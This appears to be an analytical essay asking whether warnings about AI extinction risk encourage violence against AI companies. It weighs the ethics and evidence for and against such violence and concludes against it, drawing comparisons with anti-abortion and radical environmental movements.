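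Blume's house and Leverage's worst teams differed more in their daily activities than in their beliefs. Brennan found that groups did well when they had practical work that could visibly succeed or fail, and badly when they spent ten hours at a time analyzing each other's motives. Brennan interviewed only ten people, some of them friends or acquaintances, so this pattern is only a hypothesis to test. It is mildly encouraging for PauseAI, because its members write to legislators and can see how many reply.

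Outsiders can make a group more closed off. Leverage's researchers stopped going to parties partly because they always had to defend their employer there. The Zizians lost their remaining friends among the rationalists after the 2019 arrests and the warning about a cult. The rationalists had reason to fear people who turned up in masks, and they could hardly have kept inviting them. But the group was now feuding with everyone who might have argued against its ideas.

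### Does apocalyptic rhetoric cause violence?

Weiss-Blatt thinks that talk of imminent doom wears down people's ability to cope with anything else and makes extreme measures look like small sacrifices. On this view, most listeners will do nothing, but a movement that reaches enough people will eventually reach someone vulnerable. Weiss-Blatt arguably showed some foresight by asking in December 2024, "Is the StopAI movement creating the next Unabomber?" Less than a year later, Kirchner reportedly renounced nonviolence. But he is not known to have attacked anyone outside his own group, and people have predicted violence from many movements that stayed peaceful.

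The philosopher Émile Torres makes a related argument about longtermism, which Torres used to accept. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is one of the most important things people can do. If extinction would end eight billion lives and prevent trillions more, almost any harm looks small beside a slight reduction in the risk. Torres thinks someone who took this arithmetic literally could excuse terrible acts. The argument applies less well to Kirchner, who talked much more about his sister and the people he loved than about the far future.

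An AI safety advocate who had phoned companies to warn them about Kirchner calls it a double standard to blame people who raise the alarm about AI for someone else's violence. The advocate says that when someone murders a politician or a commentator, people generally blame a deranged individual rather than a whole movement. This overstates how restrained American politics is. President Trump blamed the rhetoric of "the radical left" on the day a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Still, it is fair to object to holding AI activists to a stricter rule than everyone else.

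The same advocate says that people worried about extinction have firmly opposed violence, and that their critics are usually the ones who claim that anyone who truly believed in the danger would be bombing AI companies. If so, the critics are spreading the inference they say they fear. Reichstadter's remark about bullets counts against the advocate's description, but the activists' record is still much closer to it than to Weiss-Blatt's. The advocate also suspects that movements turn violent mostly because the authorities repress them, but acknowledges exceptions such as the bombing of abortion clinics. Activists against AI have faced little repression so far. The longest sentence for a blockade seems to be Kaufmyn's seven days.

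Ellen's response to Kirchner's disappearance was closer to a concession. By asking activists to stop predicting that AGI might kill everyone by 2027, Ellen implied that the deadline had done harm, at least to the people who repeated it. Ellen still opposed building AGI and thought it dangerous. Someone can give up the deadline, the word "murder" and the description of executives as psychopaths and still claim that AI might cause human extinction. Sun similarly says that "there are multiple ways to say a true thing" when discussing rationalists and effective altruists, two closely linked communities that prize honesty even when it hurts them socially.

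Weiss-Blatt believes the extinction argument is misleading, so on that view nothing would be lost if activists stopped making it. But if activists who believe the argument stayed silent, they would be hiding a danger to everyone in order to avoid a small risk of violence. Both sides can still agree that "These people want to see you dead" is false and inflammatory. Deadlines are a harder case, because an activist who honestly expects AGI in two years can hardly be asked to pretend otherwise. That activist can still say how uncertain the estimate is.

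Veilleux-Lepage puts more of the blame on executives who present AI as inevitable, which he calls "AI evangelism." At a panel in July 2026, he said they were "inflaming some of the grievances," according to The National. He also objected to executives who treat any regulation as a concession to extremists. In his view, New York's pause on new data centers while officials study their effects gives people a way to hold someone accountable.

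His explanation covers cases that Weiss-Blatt's does not. The Justice Department says that opposition to AI data centers was one of several motives behind a foiled plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June 2026. People can oppose data centers without having heard of superintelligence. Sun, too, expects more violence from what she calls AI populism, the belief that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on everyone else. She doesn't blame AI safety writing for the attack on Altman's home, but thinks such acts "should be an expected consequence," especially of inflammatory rhetoric. She wrote within days of the attack and counted the April 12 gunfire as a second one, so she based her sense of a pattern partly on an incident that probably had nothing to do with AI.

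### What evidence would separate these views

No study appears to have tested whether apocalyptic talk about AI makes anyone more violent. Research on milder language suggests that apocalyptic talk could affect a minority. In survey experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with or without violent metaphors, such as "fight" in place of "work." The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not among people in general. Weiss-Blatt describes roughly the same pattern, although the experiments measured opinions rather than violent behavior, and the metaphors were much milder than accusations of mass murder.

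Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI. One group would read that extinction is a serious risk that governments can still reduce. A second would read that extinction is certain within three years, a third that named executives are committing murder, and a fourth would read executives' own statements that AI is inevitable and will take most jobs. If only the second and third messages raised support for violence, activists could keep warning about the risk without claiming that extinction is certain or accusing executives of murder. If the fourth message also raised support, that would strongly support Veilleux-Lepage's argument. The main difficulty is that very few people say they would use violence. To reliably detect a rise from 3 to 4 percent, researchers would need about 5,300 people for each message, and they would still be measuring what people say, not what they do.

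For evidence about conduct, researchers could compare people who made threats with activists who heard the same speeches but made none. Kirchner and Reichstadter are the only such pair so far. Both used the language of murder, and Reichstadter's was if anything more violent. But Kirchner reportedly gave up on nonviolence, just after his group had chosen a gentler message. The language clearly wasn't enough by itself, but it could still have made Kirchner's decision more likely, and a comparison of two people can't show whether it did.

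OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the best data, because they receive threats and presumably record when each one arrived and what the sender wrote. If activists' rhetoric is an important cause, threats should contain their phrases and become more common after their campaigns. If executives are to blame, threats should contain quotes from them and become more common after they make announcements about lost jobs. A rise after arrests or police raids would support the advocate who blames repression. The results might still be hard to interpret, because activists and politicians often quote the executives. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has released a popular video against AI that consists largely of clips of the industry's leaders describing what they are about to do.

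## Would a real danger of extinction justify violence?

Activists against AI often face the argument that anyone who truly believed AI was about to kill everyone would use force to stop it. On this view, activists who stay peaceful can't mean what they say, and those who do mean it are dangerous. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune (2026) reported that some people online blamed "AI doomers," and this argument is one way to support that charge.

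The argument that a real danger of extinction would justify violence deserves a serious answer, since few people condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. If one death could save eight billion people, an activist who refused to cause it might seem to care more about their own innocence than about everyone's lives. Anti-abortion killers reasoned in much the same way about unborn children.

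The reasoning depends on three claims: that AI will probably kill everyone unless someone stops it, that it is right to harm a few people to save everyone, and that violence would make extinction less likely. Activists and critics argue mostly about the first claim. The third is the weakest, and people who make the challenge seldom defend it.

Within days of the attack, Yudkowsky answered the challenge in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He points out that some critics infer that a belief must be false because it might excuse violence. But whether AI is dangerous depends on how AI works, not on whether someone could misuse the belief. He then argues that violence would not prevent extinction, so a sincere believer has no reason to commit it. He compares the challenge to asking how sure parents must be that their child has cancer before they start killing puppies, which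 would not cure the cancer however sure they were.

One reader replied that the comparison would persuade nobody who was tempted by violence, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence over AI. That is fair, and a better comparison might be someone who attacks a tobacco executive to save a relative from lung cancer. The executive is partly to blame, but the attack doesn't stop cigarettes from being sold.

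The charge of insincerity also misunderstands how people act on their beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko estimated that hardly anyone with radical beliefs acts on them violently, and people can show that they mean something in other ways. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to campaign in Oakland, according to KQED. Kaufmyn raised a version of the challenge herself when she asked reporters what they would do if they believed what she did, and her own response was to block a door and go to jail.

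### What one chance in 100,000 is worth

Suppose an attack would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, say from 5 percent to 4.999 percent. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 80,000 lives, which is the average number saved if the same gamble could be repeated many times. The attack seems easy to justify if that number is weighed against one victim.

But this sum assumes that the attack can only help. It could also raise the risk, by turning the public against AI safety, giving governments a reason to treat its supporters as a security problem, or making companies more secretive. If the possible help and the possible harm are the same size, the calculation becomes:

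expected lives saved = 80,000 × (chance that it helps − chance that it backfires)

If the attack is as likely to backfire as to help, the expected gain is zero, and someone has still been hurt. If it has a 40 percent chance of helping and a 60 percent chance of backfiring, the expected loss is 16,000 lives.

Raising the stakes doesn't make violence easier to justify. Counting trillions of future people, as a longtermist does, multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss by the same enormous number, so whether the total is positive or negative still depends only on which outcome is likelier. High stakes also make side effects matter more, contrary to the claim that the stakes are too high to worry about them.

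Someone who puts the chance of helping at 60 percent would instead calculate a gain of 16,000 lives. But an attacker would need to know whether the attack would help or harm, and the effect would be far too small for anyone to observe, even afterwards. A slight bias in the guess would be enough to turn a loss into an apparent gain.

The people who act are also likely to be the ones who misjudged whether acting would help. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. If 1,000 activists separately consider an attack that would in fact do harm, and each has a 1 percent chance of mistakenly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. The other 990 or so judge correctly, but that doesn't prevent the attack if one person can act without asking them. Bostrom and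 his colleagues suggest that each person should take into account that others with the same information have decided against acting, which a lone actor fails to do.

### The conditions for defending others by force

Whether violence is justified depends on more than the expected number of lives saved. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even if the five were certain to survive. The ethics of self-defense is a better guide to when someone may use force, because it deals with people who are responsible for a threat. According to Gazetteer SF, the AI researcher David Krueger said at a Stop AI press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads." Krueger was calling for nonviolent action. But if the comparison were exact, violence would also seem permissible, since most people think a bystander may shoot a gunman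 to save hostages.

Philosophers and courts usually ask whether the threat is imminent, whether force is necessary, proportionate and likely to work, and whether the target is liable, meaning they have lost the usual right not to be harmed.

Nobody knows when or whether a company will build a superintelligence, so the danger is not imminent in the ordinary sense of being about to happen. Activists can reply that waiting would be fatal, because nobody could switch such a system off. This reply has some merit, because imminence matters mainly as a sign that no other way out is left. If a kidnapper tells a captive that he will kill her in a week, and today is her only chance to escape, most people think she may use force today. But unlike the activists, she knows who is going to kill her and when, and she has nobody to call for help.

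Activists against AI have not run out of lawful options, because they are still introducing the issue to legislators. Connor Leahy, US executive director of ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators on the danger, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that most of the people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the issue, and that many are very concerned once they have. Even one conversation may have a small effect. Yudkowsky says he told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers that AI could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added limits on exporting AI chips, and he thinks his remark may have contributed.

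Proportion compares the harm an attack does with the harm it would actually prevent. A would-be attacker can claim to meet this condition more easily than any other, because harm to one person is tiny beside the death of everyone, and even a small reduction in the risk would seem to outweigh it. Ruling out violence on grounds of proportion alone would then seem to require arguing that the danger is very small. But if the attack would prevent nothing, even a minor injury is out of proportion, however great the danger.

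The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive force when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. The heads of AI companies are responsible for what their companies do, and some have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. But they are creating a risk, and may sincerely think they are reducing it by building the technology before someone more careless does. That makes them more like people who drive dangerously fast than like gunmen. A junior engineer is responsible for only a tiny part of the risk, and a receptionist or a neighbor for none of it. An attack can also harm people the attacker doesn't blame, and one of the attempted murder charges against Moreno-Gama concerns a security guard.

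The comparison with a gunman fails completely on the last condition, a reasonable prospect of success. Shooting the gunman makes the hostages safe, but if someone kills a chief executive, the board appoints another. Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to close the company, he would be fired and replaced, and that if Google stopped its research, the staff would go elsewhere. Shutting down a whole company would not stop the work either, because its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Yudkowsky thinks that if 5 percent of AI research closed, everyone would still die, only slightly later.

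This argument may go too far, because a few months' delay could be valuable if governments used the time to agree on a treaty. Another reader suggested that the attacker might have hoped to frighten other executives, who want money and prestige but don't want to die violently. Fear could have some effect, but frightened executives can hire guards, work in secret and ask the government for protection, all of which would make it harder for outsiders to check what the companies are building. Attacks could also lead legislators to spend the time gained on security instead of a treaty.

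Not every philosopher accepts that force must have a chance of succeeding. Daniel Statman points out that we don't blame victims who fight back against hopeless odds, such as the Jews who rose up in the Warsaw Ghetto. They had a right to resist even if they could not survive. But they were fighting the people who were killing them, they had no lawful alternative, and resistance could hardly have made their fate worse. Someone who attacked an AI company would endanger others while claiming to act on behalf of humanity, most of whom have not asked anyone to do so.

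### Rules for people who can't trust their own judgment

Yudkowsky argued against murder for a good cause long before anyone firebombed an AI executive's home. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that humans run on "corrupted hardware." Our ancestors spread their genes partly by seizing power while sincerely believing they were doing it for the tribe, and we inherited that tendency. The feeling that a violent or dishonest act serves the greater good is therefore poor evidence that it does.

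The remedy is a rule that nobody may commit murder for the tribe's sake, even when the murder would benefit the tribe. This sounds contradictory, and Yudkowsky considered saying "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe" instead, which would make more sense. But he noticed that people would reply that, in their case, the murder really would benefit the tribe. The softer wording would therefore fail to stop people who are sure they are right, and they are the most dangerous.

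Philosophers sometimes test such rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger in front of it. Yudkowsky answers that no human could be as certain of the facts as the story requires, so the question is about some other kind of being. He then admits that this is "a dodge," because people really are sometimes forced to make terrible choices. He judges rules by their results, so his rule against murder is not absolute, but he thinks humans get better results by refusing to murder than by deciding each case on its merits.

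An exception for extinction would lift the rule against violence in the situation where a person's own judgment is least reliable. Large stakes make people worse at judging, because almost any plan looks worthwhile compared with the end of the world, and the chance to be the person who saved everyone is very flattering. This counts against the argument that large enough stakes justify breaking a rule that exists only because of its results.

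The rule has failed in Yudkowsky's own circles. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, some effective altruists cited the essay while condemning its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors. A jury later convicted him of fraud. But the essay does weaken the charge of insincerity. Yudkowsky stated his objection more than 17 years before the attack on Altman's home, so he can't have invented it to limit the damage.

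### Private violence and state force

Yudkowsky supports some uses of force. In a 2023 essay in TIME, he called for an international ban on training large AI models and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Critics often quote this as a call to bomb data centers and an invitation to private attackers.

Treating the essay as support for private violence misreads it. A government that enforces a treaty announces the rule first, and anyone can avoid the strike by obeying it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." People can't predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb. A treaty could also cover every country, while a private attacker can at most disrupt one building. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger can therefore support the treaty and oppose the attacker. Leahy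 similarly wants governments to make building superintelligence a crime, as building a nuclear bomb is.

Torres criticizes the TIME essay for accepting a risk of nuclear war, which could kill billions of people, to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen. The essay did say that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky now gives the example of North Korea building a secret data center with stolen chips. He would have the allies warn the country and then, if diplomacy failed, strike with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate, because that would be suicidal.

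North Korea is an easy case. Enforcing the ban against the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are, would be much harder. Torres is right that weighing a war against human extinction can make even a nuclear war seem acceptable, and governments can be as wrong as anyone about whether an airstrike would make people safer. This is a good reason to examine the proposed treaty closely, but proposing a treaty does not give private individuals permission to attack.

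Some readers rejected the distinction. One argued that a state can behave as unpredictably as a vigilante, and that Parliament was right to fight Charles I of England because the king had broken the rules he claimed to uphold. On this view, people with no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves against anyone who seems to be trying to kill them. The argument may well be right about tyrannies, but people in the United States who fear AI still have other recourse, even after losing a political argument for three years, because they can vote, sue, publish and march.

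### The necessity defense in court

Stop AI's members tried to persuade a court that the danger excused breaking the law, though only for a blockade. Before locking OpenAI's doors in February 2025, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" against an imminent threat. He, Kirchner and Kaufmyn admitted to KQED that they had obstructed the company.

Only Kaufmyn's case is known to have reached a jury. In California, defendants who plead necessity must show, among other things, that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and did not create a greater danger than the one they tried to prevent. These requirements resemble the moral conditions for defensive force. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and wanted Altman to testify, but a judge canceled the subpoena that Stop AI had served on him onstage.

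The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about the technology for years. It found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn said the verdict "made me disappointed in humans." Mishaan said the judge, Michael Begert, later dismissed the count of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and had to serve seven.

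Jurors were not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). They could have believed everything Russell told them about the danger and still thought that Kaufmyn had legal alternatives. The police had offered the protesters one, the public sidewalk, and with the offices closed the blockade could not have delayed OpenAI's work by much. The San Francisco District Attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end," which overstates the significance of a conviction for sitting in front of a locked door.

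British climate activists have had mixed results with similar arguments. The Canary reported that a judge refused to let two people who sprayed paint inside Heathrow Airport plead necessity or self-defense. But in February 2026 a jury unanimously acquitted six health workers who had cracked windows at the bank JP Morgan, even though they had no legal defense left, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*. Jurors can evidently sympathize with people who damage property for a cause, but they are much less likely to forgive an attack on a person. The common law has traditionally not accepted necessity as a defense to murder.

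### Does violence help a cause?

Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known statistics come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is mainly because ordinary people are more willing to join a peaceful campaign. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one. Large and varied crowds also make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

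Critics point out that people may take up arms mostly where peaceful protest has no chance, which would make violence look less effective than it is, although Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for differences between countries. Their categories are also broad. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) showed that many supposedly nonviolent uprisings included riots and stone-throwing, and that this unarmed violence often accompanied moves toward democracy. Peaceful campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent had succeeded since 2010, though only 8 percent of violent ones had.

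Another objection, from a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, is that violent movements that win write the histories and tend to play down their violence, while governments have good reason to tell discontented people that violence never works. The American Revolution was violent and succeeded. This is a reasonable warning against saying that violence always fails, but a revolution fought by an army is very different from throwing a firebomb at a gate.

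Chenoweth and Stephan's figures fit the movements against AI badly for the same reason. They cover attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI want new laws and a treaty. Stop AI also can't rely on the finding that no government withstood active protest by 3.5 percent of its people, because that would take about 12 million people in the United States, and about 20 came to Kaufmyn's press conference before the trial.

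Research on terrorism is somewhat closer, because it includes small groups with demands about policy. Max Abrahms (2006) examined 28 groups that the US government listed as terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved only about 7 percent of their 42 policy aims. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Many of the groups wanted things that no government would easily give, such as the destruction of a state, which may explain part of their failure. But a worldwide ban on superintelligence is also a large demand.

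Omar Wasow (2020) studied a closer case still, the effect of Black-led protests on voters in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Nonviolent protest was especially effective when the police or white mobs attacked the protesters, because newspapers then wrote about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, coverage and political speeches shifted toward crime and disorder.

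Wasow used rainfall to test whether violence changed votes. Riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors in some places. Since rain in April should not affect an election in November in any other way, comparing wet and dry areas is a little like running an experiment. Wasow estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to make Richard Nixon president.

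The range is wide, and other riots have had other effects. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more willing to fund public schools. Violence by many people with an obvious grievance may sometimes persuade others to address it. But both studies are about mass unrest, so they provide little evidence about one man acting alone. If anything, a lone attack seems less likely to win concessions, because it doesn't show that many people share the grievance.

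Another of the essay's readers, who had reviewed the research on protest, put the probability that violent protests don't work at 80 percent and the probability that they backfire at 40 percent. These estimates seem about right, because the evidence against the claim that violence helps is much stronger than the evidence that it always backfires. The first estimate is enough for the expected-value argument, since an attack that achieves nothing still harms its victim.

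### What disruption does

Much of what people call radical protest hurts nobody, and its effects differ from those of violence. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after learning that its members had blocked a highway or vandalized property. Support fell even among people who already sympathized with the cause, mostly because they thought the protesters had behaved immorally.

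Yet the same acts can help a movement's moderates, which is called the positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people on animal rights and climate activism. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, which could include property destruction or violence, produced this effect, but radical demands alone did not.

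This is the best evidence for the usefulness of violence, and it is quite limited. The experiments measured how people felt about a group they had just read about, not whether any law changed. People also have to be able to tell the two groups apart, which participants could do easily because the researchers described each group separately. After a real attack, many people hear only that an opponent of AI has tried to kill someone, and the press looks for the suspect's links to groups like PauseAI. A moderate group can hardly benefit from the contrast if the public thinks it belongs to the same movement as the attacker.

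The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory, though for disruption rather than violence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's ring road in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organization. The study could not compare them with people who had never heard of the blockade, so other news might explain part of the change.

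If AI protests work the same way, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look sensible to legislators without gaining Stop AI any support. But people would first have to notice the blockades. Reichstadter told KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world," yet Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to send a reporter to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Stop AI has since begun protesting at City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies."

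## Which movements with absolute stakes produced violence, and how?

Opponents of abortion, radical environmentalists and enemies of modern technology have all claimed that too much was at stake for compromise, and some people in each group have committed crimes. Anti-abortion violence has killed 11 people in the United States since 1993. Radical environmentalists and animal-rights activists committed more than 1,000 crimes there between 1970 and 2007, and may have killed one person. Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy industrial society, killed three people, acting alone.

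| | Anti-abortion movement | Radical environmental and animal-rights movements | Violence against technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Millions of lives, each equal to a born child's | All living things, or animals in farms and laboratories | Human freedom and "wild nature" |
| When violence began | First clinic arson in 1976, first murder in 1993 | Sabotage from the 1970s, with a steep rise in the 1990s | Kaczynski's bombs in 1978, a Mexican group's in 2011 |
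| Who committed it | Lone killers; individuals and small groups of arsonists | Individuals and small cells, mostly against property | A recluse, then small cells |
| What the mainstream did | Condemned the murders, while a fringe praised them | Used legal methods; even most saboteurs forbade harming people | Had no mass movement; other radicals mostly kept their distance |
| How it ended | It hasn't, though murders are now years apart | Attacks fell sharply after 2001 | Police caught Kaczynski in 1996, but he still has imitators |

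### From blockades to murder

The Supreme Court legalized abortion across the United States in 1973. By 1994, opponents counted more than 30 million abortions since the ruling, and regarded each as the killing of a child. The first clinic arson was in 1976, and a series of bombings followed in 1978, according to *Safety Security* by the National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers. In the late 1980s, a group called Operation Rescue organized mass blockades, at which people sat in front of clinic doors and waited to be arrested. The first murder was in March 1993, when Michael Griffin shot David Gunn, a doctor in Pensacola, Florida.

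The National Abortion Federation's *2024 Violence & Disruption Report* counts 1,071 blockades, 203 arsons, 42 bombings, 26 attempted murders and 11 murders from 1977 to 2024. Police made 33,914 arrests at the blockades, or about 3,000 for every murder. Some people were arrested many times, but civil disobedience clearly did not lead most participants to murder.

The totals are inexact. Many clinics don't report incidents, so the true number of threats and break-ins is probably much higher. But the federation's list of arsons includes a fire that a burglar set to hide a burglary, one that led to a conviction for insurance fraud, and one that the authorities judged unrelated to abortion. The murder count is the most reliable figure because murders are unlikely to be missed.

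Seven men committed or stand accused of all 11 murders, and each seems to have attacked alone. The dead were four doctors, two clinic workers, a volunteer escort, two police officers and two visitors to a clinic. Arsonists more often worked together. In California, for example, a court convicted seven people of conspiracy over a 1987 bombing. Rachelle Shannon is the clearest case of one person escalating. She pleaded guilty to six arsons and two acid attacks, and she shot and wounded the Kansas doctor George Tiller in August 1993.

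Most anti-abortion activists joined for reasons other than having concluded that abortion was murder. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed people in four American cities for *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008). Many had vague or mixed views when a friend or someone from church first took them to an event, and some had supported legal abortion. They became convinced by taking part. Munson also found that activists usually stuck to one kind of work, such as lobbying, helping pregnant women or protesting at clinics, which doesn't fit the idea that a movement leads its members step by step toward violence.

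Munson did not study the killers, who may have joined for different reasons. But an activist who joins through friends risks losing those friends by turning violent. Paul Hill no longer belonged to his church when he committed the movement's second and third murders.

### Hill's argument and the replies

Hill was a Presbyterian minister. One Presbyterian body withdrew his credentials in 1992, and another excommunicated him in 1993 for advocating the killing of abortion doctors. After Gunn's murder, Hill sent the Christian writer Gary North a draft paper titled "Was the killing of Dr. Gunn Just?", as North (1994) recalled in *Gary North to Paul Hill*. In July 1994, Hill shot and killed another Pensacola doctor, John Britton, and Britton's escort, James Barrett. Florida executed him in 2003.

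Hill called the shooting justifiable homicide, arguing that people may defend an unborn child with any force they may use to defend a born one. Anyone who believes that a fetus has the same moral status as a toddler, and who would let a bystander shoot a man about to kill a toddler, must accept Hill's conclusion or find another difference between the cases. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* put this challenge to opponents of abortion who compared it to the Holocaust, since killing a death-camp guard would surely have been right if it slowed the murders.

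*Killing Abortionists* (Alvare, Arkes and colleagues), a December 1994 symposium in the religious magazine First Things, tried to answer Hill. All 17 contributors opposed abortion. Several relied on a Christian doctrine that people may use force to stop an attacker, even if the attacker dies, but may not intend to kill. Hill planned to kill Britton, so the doctrine condemns him. But it would also seem to condemn a private citizen who ambushed a camp guard, and many people who reject Hill's conclusion would not accept that.

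Others said that Hill had no authority to kill. Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek argued that even a justified revolution needs backing beyond a private citizen's own judgment. Hill's church had expelled him, so he could hardly claim to act for a community.

Bernard Nathanson, a doctor, accepted more of Hill's reasoning than most. He wrote that Hill would have been justified in using lethal force if he had caught Britton starting an abortion and nothing else would have stopped it. But Nathanson objected that Hill had appointed himself judge and executioner while he could still turn to the courts, the legislatures and street protest. He contrasted Hill with the men who had no lawful way to protest when they killed the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich in occupied Prague in 1942.

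Frederica Mathewes-Green thought killing doctors was futile because a woman who wanted an abortion would pay someone else. Later research largely supports this. The economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer found in 2011 that attacks on clinics reduced abortions nearby, but that the overall effect was much smaller because women traveled elsewhere.

One contributor to the symposium, the jurisprudence professor Hadley Arkes, had no good answer to Hill. He thought that Hill's act and the doctor's "cannot stand on the same moral plane," and asked whether the press would have called Jews "religious zealots" for killing guards on their way to Auschwitz. Arkes opposed endorsing Hill mainly because he thought the public would take it as permission for lawless killing, and wrote that "we bite our lips and hold back." A reader tempted by Hill's argument would have learned that a respected scholar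 thought it dangerous to discuss, but not that it was wrong.

Robert George, a Princeton professor, parodied politicians who say they personally oppose abortion but would not impose that view on others. He wrote that he was "personally opposed to killing abortionists" but would not impose his view either. The parody did not address Hill's argument. After a gunman murdered Tiller in 2009, George condemned the killing in earnest. Feuerherd's *From 'Moderately Pro-Choice' to 'Gravely Wicked'* printed the two statements together.

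Critics drew opposite conclusions from the anti-abortion movement's condemnation of Hill. A reader quoted in First Things' *March Letters* (1995) said the contributors were in no position to condemn Hill, who was "an extension of themselves." First Things' *Baby Talk* (1995) argued instead that opponents of abortion often say things they don't mean, and that their horror at Hill showed they did not think of a fetus as a child. Activists against AI now hear both charges, that they are in no position to condemn violence committed for their cause and that condemning it shows they don't believe their own claims.

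### What condemnation and the law achieved

After Gunn's murder, the evangelical magazine Christianity Today called nonviolence mandatory. Its article *Murder in Pensacola* acknowledged that killing can seem better than losing thousands of unborn lives when patient protest fails, but told Christians that God calls them "not to be effective, but to be faithful." Under this rule, a believer can't justify violence by arguing that it would work. The National Right to Life Committee, the largest mainstream group, also condemned Hill's attack.

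Not everyone condemned the killings. After John Salvi killed two workers at clinics in Massachusetts in December 1994, supporters gathered outside the jail with signs that read "We Love You, John," according to Sojourners, a Christian magazine. Some condemnations were grudging. Francis Canavan, a contributor to the symposium, called Hill's act unjustified but wrote that the murdered doctors deserved "no special sympathy." The tone was firmer by 2009, when First Things' *Murder Is Wrong* told readers not to justify Tiller's murder and quoted an anti-slavery society that had promised never to support the use of force, even by slaves. Nobody can say how many would-be attackers such statements stopped.

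Congress responded to Gunn's murder with the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act of 1994, which made it a federal crime to block a clinic or threaten its staff. The National Abortion Federation says anti-abortion violence then fell by 30 percent, but 10 of the 11 murders came after the law. The law seems to have worked much better against blockades, of which the federation recorded only one in 2023 and 2024 combined. A short prison sentence is more likely to deter someone who wants to sit in a doorway than someone who expects to die or spend life in prison.

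Recent events support this. In 2025, President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under FACE, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law only in extraordinary circumstances. Blockades rose from one to six that year, and two of the people Trump had pardoned took part in one of them, according to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. The report also shows death threats rising from 38 to 81, still far below the total of about 258 that the federation's two reports together imply for 2023.

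Stopping the blockades of abortion clinics may have led to violence by convincing the most committed activists that they had no other option left. The timing neither confirms this nor rules it out. The FACE Act, which banned blockades, can't have provoked David Gunn's murder, because he was killed in 1993 and the law passed in 1994. But arrests and lawsuits had already worn activists down and ended the biggest blockades by 1993, so that earlier crackdown could have contributed.

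### Sabotage with a rule against killing

Radical environmentalists believe that other living things matter for their own sake and not just because humans need them. Many also expect ecological collapse. Animal-rights activists care about creatures that can suffer, and usually focus on farms, fur and laboratories. The two movements overlap, and three names dominate their history of sabotage:

- **The Animal Liberation Front (ALF)** broke away from a milder group of British anti-hunting activists in 1976. It freed animals and damaged the property of people who used them.
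- **Earth First!** began in the United States in 1980 under Dave Foreman, a former wilderness lobbyist. Its members were known for "monkeywrenching," small-scale sabotage against logging and construction.
- **The Earth Liberation Front (ELF)** was the work of former Earth First! members in Britain in 1992, and became notorious for arson.

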